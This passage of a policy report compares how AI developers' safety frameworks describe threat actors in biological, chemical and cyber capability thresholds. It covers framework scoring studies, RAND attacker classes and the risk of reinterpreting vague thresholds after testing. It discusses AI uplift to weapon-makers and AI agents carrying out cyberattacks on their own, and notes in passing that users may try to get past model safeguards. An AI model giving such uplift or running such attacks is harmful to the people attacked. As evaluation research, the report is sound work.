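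In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the research organisation Epoch AI similarly says that existing evaluations arguably miss important physical obstacles to making a bioweapon. It is unsure how much weight this objection deserves, and says that trials in which people do physical work are probably needed to answer it. It also found that developers often publish too little about their biological evaluations for outsiders to know what the evaluations measure.

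The inference can also fail in the other direction, because a model might do poorly on expert science questions but still help a novice plan an attack, buy materials or avoid attention. Even an open-weight model that failed every chemical task gave at least "possibly enabling" answers to 8 of Meta's 13 operational tasks. Such help could also matter to a scientist who knows the chemistry but has no experience of crime.

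Hacking tests often make it easier to infer what a beginner could do with a model. If the model completes a realistic attack after a single instruction, its user does not have to understand the steps or carry them out by hand. Muse Spark 1.1's unguided score of 92.9 percent on Cybench is therefore fairly direct evidence that a beginner could use it to solve similar puzzles. It is weaker evidence about real attacks, in which the target may respond and the attacker is not told which flaw to look for.

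Expert benchmarks are better suited to thresholds that concern people who are already skilled, but trials are still needed because a model that outscores an expert on test questions may save that expert months of work or only a few hours. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 therefore focused on whether the model could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. MCNAIR still urged Anthropic to expand its "human-run evaluations" and work with outside groups on new tests.

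## Which wording is more precise

No developer describes threat actors precisely for both weapons and cyberattacks. For weapons, the most precise descriptions come from Anthropic, which describes a well-funded team, and G42, which describes a beginner in biology. For cyberattacks, they come from Magic, which describes a computer science student, and Amazon, which describes an attacker with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking.

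An actor description passes the three tests of precision if it limits the actor's skill from below and above, states the field, number of people and resources, and would lead two assessors to put the same person in the same class. The last column of this table is an estimate, not the result of a trial:

| Subject | Developer and actor | Limits on skill | Field, number, resources | Would assessors agree? |
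|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Anthropic: people with basic technical backgrounds | Lower; upper only implied | Any science or technology field | Mostly |
| Weapons | Anthropic: well-resourced team | Both | A team with "millions of dollars" | Mostly |
| Weapons | OpenAI: "novice" | Lower; upper only implied | A "relevant" field | Partly |
| Weapons | OpenAI: "expert" | Neither | None | Unlikely |
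| Weapons | Google: low to medium resourced actors | Neither | Resources, without amounts | Unlikely |
| Weapons | Microsoft: three skill tiers | By education, except the lowest tier | A "related" field for experts | Mostly for experts |
| Weapons | Amazon: "non-subject matter expert" | Upper only | None | Unlikely for scientists |
| Weapons | Meta: small cells and skilled groups | Ranked but undefined | Number and resources, without amounts | Partly |
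| Weapons | xAI: "malicious actor" | Neither | None | Yes, because anyone can fit |
| Weapons | G42: beginner in biology | Both | Biology, one person | Mostly |
| Weapons | Magic: "non-expert" and "expert" | One limit each | None | Partly |
| Cyber | OpenAI: "small organizations" | Neither | Number, without a figure | Partly |
| Cyber | Microsoft: three skill tiers | Ranked but undefined | Resources for the top tier, without amounts | Unlikely |
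| Cyber | Amazon: moderately skilled actor | Both, roughly | Hacking, one person | Mostly |
| Cyber | xAI: "less sophisticated" and "well-resourced" actors | Upper only, for one of them | Resources, without amounts | Unlikely |
| Cyber | Magic: talented student | Both, roughly | Computer science, one person, three months, $1 million | Mostly |
| Cyber | Shanghai AI Laboratory: "semi-knowledgeable" actor | Both, loosely | One person | Unlikely |

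NVIDIA, Cohere and Naver are missing because they set no capability thresholds. Google, Meta and G42 have cyber thresholds but do not describe an attacker in them.

Microsoft's wording is more precise on weapons, and Amazon's is more precise on cyberattacks. Each company gives an example of the actor's education level for one threat but not the other, so the vaguer wording probably does not reflect a general objection to being specific.

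### Four people and the weapons thresholds

Consider four imagined actors:

- a chemistry graduate with a bachelor's degree, working alone on a few thousand dollars of savings
- a virologist with a PhD and an ordinary salary, also working alone
- a second-year computer security student who has taken two courses on hacking and none in biology or chemistry
- a team of eight biologists and chemists with recent doctorates and $5 million

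| Developer | Chemistry graduate | Virologist | Security student | Funded team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Medium-skilled | Expert on biological weapons; unclear for chemical ones | Medium-skilled, on a literal reading | Expert |
| Amazon | Probably a non-expert | No clear answer | Non-expert | No clear answer |
| Meta | Moderate skill, but not a cell | High-skilled, but not a group | Low skill, but not a cell | Well-resourced, high-skilled group |
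| xAI | "Malicious actor" | "Malicious actor" | "Malicious actor" | "Malicious actor" |
| Anthropic | Basic technical background | No clear answer | Probably a basic technical background | Well-resourced team |
| OpenAI | Novice | Expert | Probably neither | Expert |
| Google | Low-resourced | Low-resourced | Low-resourced | No clear answer |

The chemistry graduate is the easiest to classify. Only Meta's wording makes this difficult, because its scenarios concern cells and groups and, read literally, don't cover someone working alone.

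A single adjective can change how the student is classified. OpenAI's definition of a novice requires a "relevant" background, which excludes someone who has only studied computers. Anthropic gives the example of a degree in any science or technology subject, and the student is halfway through one. Microsoft's "STEM education" puts the student in the same tier as the chemistry graduate, who would be far more capable in a laboratory.

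The virologist may be the most dangerous of the three individuals, but the wording used by Amazon, Anthropic and Meta doesn't clearly cover this person. For Amazon, it depends on whether the "subject" is virology or weapons. In Anthropic's terms, the virologist has much more than a basic background but isn't a team. Microsoft and OpenAI both have a threshold that would plainly apply if a model helped lone virologists create a highly dangerous new virus.

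Anthropic's wording fits the funded team best because $5 million and recent doctorates match its example. It would not fit if one of the eight members were already among the few hundred leading specialists, because the team would not need the model to take a specialist's place. Google's wording leaves the case unclear because $5 million could be a medium or a high level of resources.

### The same people and the cyber thresholds

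For cyberattacks, suppose that the funded team consists of eight experienced hackers. The chemistry graduate and the virologist have no security training, so they can share a column:

| Developer | Chemistry graduate or virologist | Security student | Funded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Low-skilled, by elimination | Low- or medium-skilled | Well-resourced and expert |
| Amazon | Less skilled than the actor described | Moderately skilled | More skilled than the actor described |
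| Meta | No actor described | No actor described | No actor described |
| xAI | "Less sophisticated", but no published threshold | Probably the same | "Well-resourced", but no published threshold |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy | Same | Same |
| OpenAI | No class for individuals | No class for individuals | Small organisation |
| Google | No actor described | No actor described | No actor described |

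Only Amazon's framework makes clear which category the student belongs to. Under Microsoft's framework, the student's category could change a model's rating. A model that meaningfully helps the student find and exploit major vulnerabilities is rated critical if the student counts as low-skilled, but no level clearly covers that kind of help if the student counts as medium-skilled.

Because Amazon describes the attacker clearly, readers can also see easily that its threshold leaves out professionals such as the hackers. A similar gap is harder to notice in a framework that never describes the attacker.

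### Have the thresholds converged?

In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum reported an emerging consensus on biological thresholds, which it called "non-expert uplift". It found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all used "slight variations" on the idea of a model that significantly helps people with little scientific expertise.

The claim is roughly right about the direction. Five of the six companies described someone with less than expert skill. Google's text at the time instead referred to a "low-resourced actor", which could describe a virologist with little money. Two companies outside the Forum's comparison, G42 and Magic, also set thresholds for non-experts.

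The variations are more than "slight", however. A cook with no scientific training counts as a non-expert under Amazon's wording and as low-skilled under Microsoft's and Meta's, but lacks the minimum background that Anthropic and OpenAI describe. The six companies come closest to agreeing about someone like the chemistry graduate. A model could help that person long before it could help the cook, so two companies that both endorse "non-expert uplift" might add safeguards at very different times.

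The companies also discussed the subject together through the Forum, so their similar wording is only weak evidence that each independently judged non-experts to be the greatest concern. The Forum found full consensus only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled actors. It acknowledged that developers must use judgement about what counts as "significant" help, and that information alone may not get someone past practical obstacles such as access to a laboratory. It therefore recommended using the threshold mainly to decide whether a model needs further assessment or safeguards. Loose wording does less harm there than in a rule for halting development.

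The evidence for convergence is weaker for cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) again reports agreement on "non-expert uplift" and adds a second shared threshold for autonomous attacks. In its list of the same six companies' wording as of January 2026, only Amazon and Microsoft describe a human attacker. The other four describe what the model can do, what it can attack or how much harm could follow.

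The claim about autonomous attacks is better supported, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon all mention automation. The Forum also finds that nearly every company treats discovering zero-days as a major step, and the list supports this for all but Google. The Forum says that frameworks generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, although Microsoft's critical level includes one.

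OpenAI added "small organizations" to its description of threat actors in May 2026. The phrase limits only the size of the group, so the change did not bring OpenAI closer to a threshold about non-experts.

### A study of twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. It adapts the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divides them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

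Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent and G42 at 24 percent. Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51 percent. The team discloses that most of its members worked at SaferAI, which had helped write G42's framework.

None of the 65 criteria scores how well a framework defines the threat actor, though several come close:

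| Criterion | What it has to do with actors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough elicitation | Testers should try as hard as potential threat actors would | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, five companies 0% |
| Changes outside the model | A company should watch for changes such as more capable attackers | Google 50%, Meta 25%, most others 10% or less |
| Clear qualitative thresholds | A threshold should give a clear signal of risk and match the tests | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta 50%, nobody higher |
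| Published risk models | A model of the risk can include the actor | Meta and xAI 50%, nobody higher |

Stelling and colleagues write in their glossary that a threat scenario specifies the type of actor, including skill level, so it is a little surprising that they apparently did not make this a separate test.

A company's score is a poor guide to how precisely it describes threat actors. G42 describes its beginner in biology more exactly than OpenAI describes its expert, but G42 scored only 25 percent for clear thresholds, half of OpenAI's score. The lower score is not necessarily a mistake, since the criterion covers every threshold and G42's cyber threshold is very vague.

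The scores are also partly out of date, because the study covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy and xAI's August 2025 framework, and both companies have since rewritten them.

### How RAND defines an attacker

Tighter definitions already exist for people who might steal a model. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", and describes each by the number of people, the time they spend and the budget for a single operation:

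| Class | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND also describes how skilled the people are and what equipment or access they start with, but in words instead of numbers, so assessors still need some judgement. For example, a lone hacker with $1 million matches one class on budget and another on staff. RAND handles such cases by asking whether an operation is about as capable as the one in the definition.

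Each budget is an upper limit, so an attacker with $50,000 exceeds OC2's and falls into OC3. Microsoft's and Meta's tiers instead describe separate types of people, so someone like the lone virologist may not fit any of them.

Google and Anthropic already use RAND's work in their frameworks, but only when they discuss security. Stelling and colleagues gave Google 50 percent for measurable security standards because it used RAND's work. All but two companies scored zero on that criterion. Google's framework describes the weapon-maker as having "low to medium" resources but gives no amounts.

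A developer could write a similar definition for weapons. It might cover up to five people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry or a life science and no postgraduate training, who work for up to a year with $100,000 and have no legitimate access to dangerous agents. This class would include the chemistry graduate but not the virologist. Anthropic's 2025 threshold came fairly close because it specified funding and a one-year limit, but the company has since dropped both details for known weapons.

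The numbers would be harder to justify than RAND's, because there have been far fewer biological attacks than hacking operations to learn from. But they only have to specify whom the threshold covers, not predict who will attack. A company would then know whom to recruit for a trial, and outsiders would know what the result means.

### The case for loose wording

Developers have reasonable arguments for staying vague, the strongest being that the science is immature. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide whether a model has reached a threshold. An exact rule written too early might force a company to act on a poor test or ignore better evidence that arrives later.

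Stelling and colleagues accept part of this argument. They argue that flexible language may be appropriate if a framework mainly helps a company learn how to manage risk, but is a problem if the framework is supposed to let outsiders hold the company to account. They conclude that current frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn to manage risk.

The second purpose has become more important since governments began writing laws around these documents. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Companies therefore have a legal incentive to avoid precise promises, but that is not a good reason for the public to accept vague ones, because the law is meant to work by exposing companies to penalties.

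The actor is usually the least sensitive part of a threat scenario, so secrecy is a weak reason to describe it vaguely. "Five biology graduates with $100,000" does not help anyone make a weapon, and RAND publishes much more detail about thieves. A detailed scenario could still show an attacker which step to work on, and both Meta and Microsoft withhold some details for security reasons.

The companies may already have better, unpublished descriptions. The Forum advises its members to write scenarios that specify the threat actor and to state their assumptions about the actor's tools, skills and resources. If they follow this advice, publishing one more sentence for each threshold would take little effort.

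### Reinterpretation after the results

The main danger of a vague description is that a company can decide what it means after seeing the results. Suppose Amazon tests a new model on equal numbers of science graduates and people with no scientific training, and measures how many complete a weapons-related task:

| Group | Without the model | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science graduates | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
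| Untrained people | 1% | 4% | 3 points |
| Everyone | 10.5% | 24.5% | 14 points |

Amazon could call the people in all these invented results "non-subject matter experts". Under the same framework, a company that wanted to release the model could emphasise the untrained group, and a cautious one could emphasise the graduates. If the text had specified science graduates, only the gain of 25 points would count.

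There is no public evidence that any of these developers has done this deliberately, but outsiders have had trouble interpreting some changes in wording. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google's framework from 2025. The older one described help with "dual-use scientific protocols", and the newer one refers to "uplift in reference scenarios". Google also merged two cyber thresholds, one of which included a numerical benchmark, into a single general one. Stelling and colleagues argue that without an explanation from the company, observers cannot tell whether such changes reflect learning or weaker commitments.

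Anthropic's revision of May 2026 is harder to judge. Its threshold for novel weapons used to cover help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and now requires a model that can stand in for a leading specialist. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to company policies, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic called the revision a clarification rather than a substantive change.

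The new wording is more precise, but it may also be harder to meet. A model that halved the time a funded team needed, without replacing any specialist, could plausibly have met the old wording but might not meet the new one. "Clarification" is a fair word for the change if Anthropic had always meant the narrower version, but outsiders could not have known that from the old text.

OpenAI partly guards against reinterpretation by deciding in advance which scores on its automated tests suggest that a model has reached a new tier. It calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but its framework does not include the scores, and the final decision is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The safeguard would be much stronger if OpenAI published the scores and the intended threat actor before testing.

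On balance, the immaturity of the science is a reason to revise a definition often rather than leave it vague. A company that learns it chose the wrong actor can change the text, date the change and explain it, and readers can then disagree with the decision. If the wording is loose enough to cover both the old and new interpretations, readers may see no change to question.

### Precise about the wrong thing

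Stelling and colleagues warn that a company could score well on their criteria with thresholds that are clear but too high to catch a dangerous model in time. G42's threshold might have this problem, because a model might help thousands of biology graduates make a weapon before it could help a beginner.

Exact numbers can also be falsely reassuring. METR observed that xAI and Magic relied on quantitative benchmarks much more than most other developers did. But xAI's answer rate did not measure how useful the answers were, and Magic's budget figure applies to very few students.

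A cyber threshold can also be precise without mentioning a threat actor. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical company, includes one for models that can carry out damaging attacks on their own at no more than the cost of hiring human experts. A model reaches this threshold if it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours.

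METR's example threshold is more precise than "low-skilled actor" because two assessors using the same challenges would probably agree on the result. They would first have to agree on which people to time, since professional penetration testers are faster than university lecturers. The threshold would also miss a model that often fails when working alone but makes a criminal gang twice as productive. METR does not present the example as a recommendation, and suggests that developers could add tiers that cover help given to human attackers.

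Besides a precise description, an assessor needs a reason to believe that the people described are the ones a model could make dangerous. Anthropic's description of a funded team is precise, and the policy justifies it by explaining that such a team lacks a leading specialist and how a model could provide that expertise. Amazon's attacker with an undergraduate's understanding is easy to identify, but Amazon does not explain why that level of skill matters more than a professional's.

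### Skill tiers when an agent does the work

All these descriptions assume that a person does much of the work, but that assumption is becoming less reliable for cyberattacks. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that, after internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, which concerns attacks without human intervention.

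Skill still seemed to matter for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, released a month earlier. Irregular judged that model more useful to highly skilled practitioners than to beginners. Both findings can be right because the two models differ in ability.

A simple calculation shows why skill could lose its importance quickly. Suppose an attack has five independent steps. A student succeeds at each step 30 percent of the time, a professional 90 percent and an AI agent 80 percent:

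| Steps the agent does | Student's chance of success | Professional's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24% | 59% |
| Four of five | 12% | 37% |
| All five | 33% | 33% |

Without the agent, the professional is about 240 times as likely to succeed as the student. When the agent does four of the five steps, the professional is three times as likely to succeed, and when it does all five, both are equally likely to succeed. The professional in this example does worse per attempt by delegating, but might delegate anyway to attack many targets at once. The Forum similarly says that autonomous systems could attack many targets continuously, while the skill and availability of human operators limit other attacks.

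A tier such as "low-skilled" is still informative if the agent leaves the hardest step to the user, though that step may differ from the ones that used to separate beginners from professionals. The user might still have to get past the model's safeguards, choose a target or turn stolen data into money, and a good programmer is not necessarily good at any of these. An assessor would do better to ask which steps remain and who can do them.

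Making a weapon differs from hacking because someone has to obtain and handle materials. An AI agent can plan an experiment, but unless it controls the laboratory equipment, a person with poor technique can still ruin the experiment. Describing threat actors by their education and practical experience should therefore remain useful for longer for weapon-makers than for hackers.

The number of potential attackers also matters more when an attack requires less skill. The Forum leaves open whether companies should worry more about a small gain for many novices or a large gain for one capable group. If an agent can run the whole attack, the potential attackers include everyone who can get access to it and pay for the computing power. Among the published frameworks, only Magic's specifies how much a cyberattacker can spend on compute, which is $1 million. That is an unusual budget for the student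 it describes, but the budget may be a better description of a future attacker than the student's degree.
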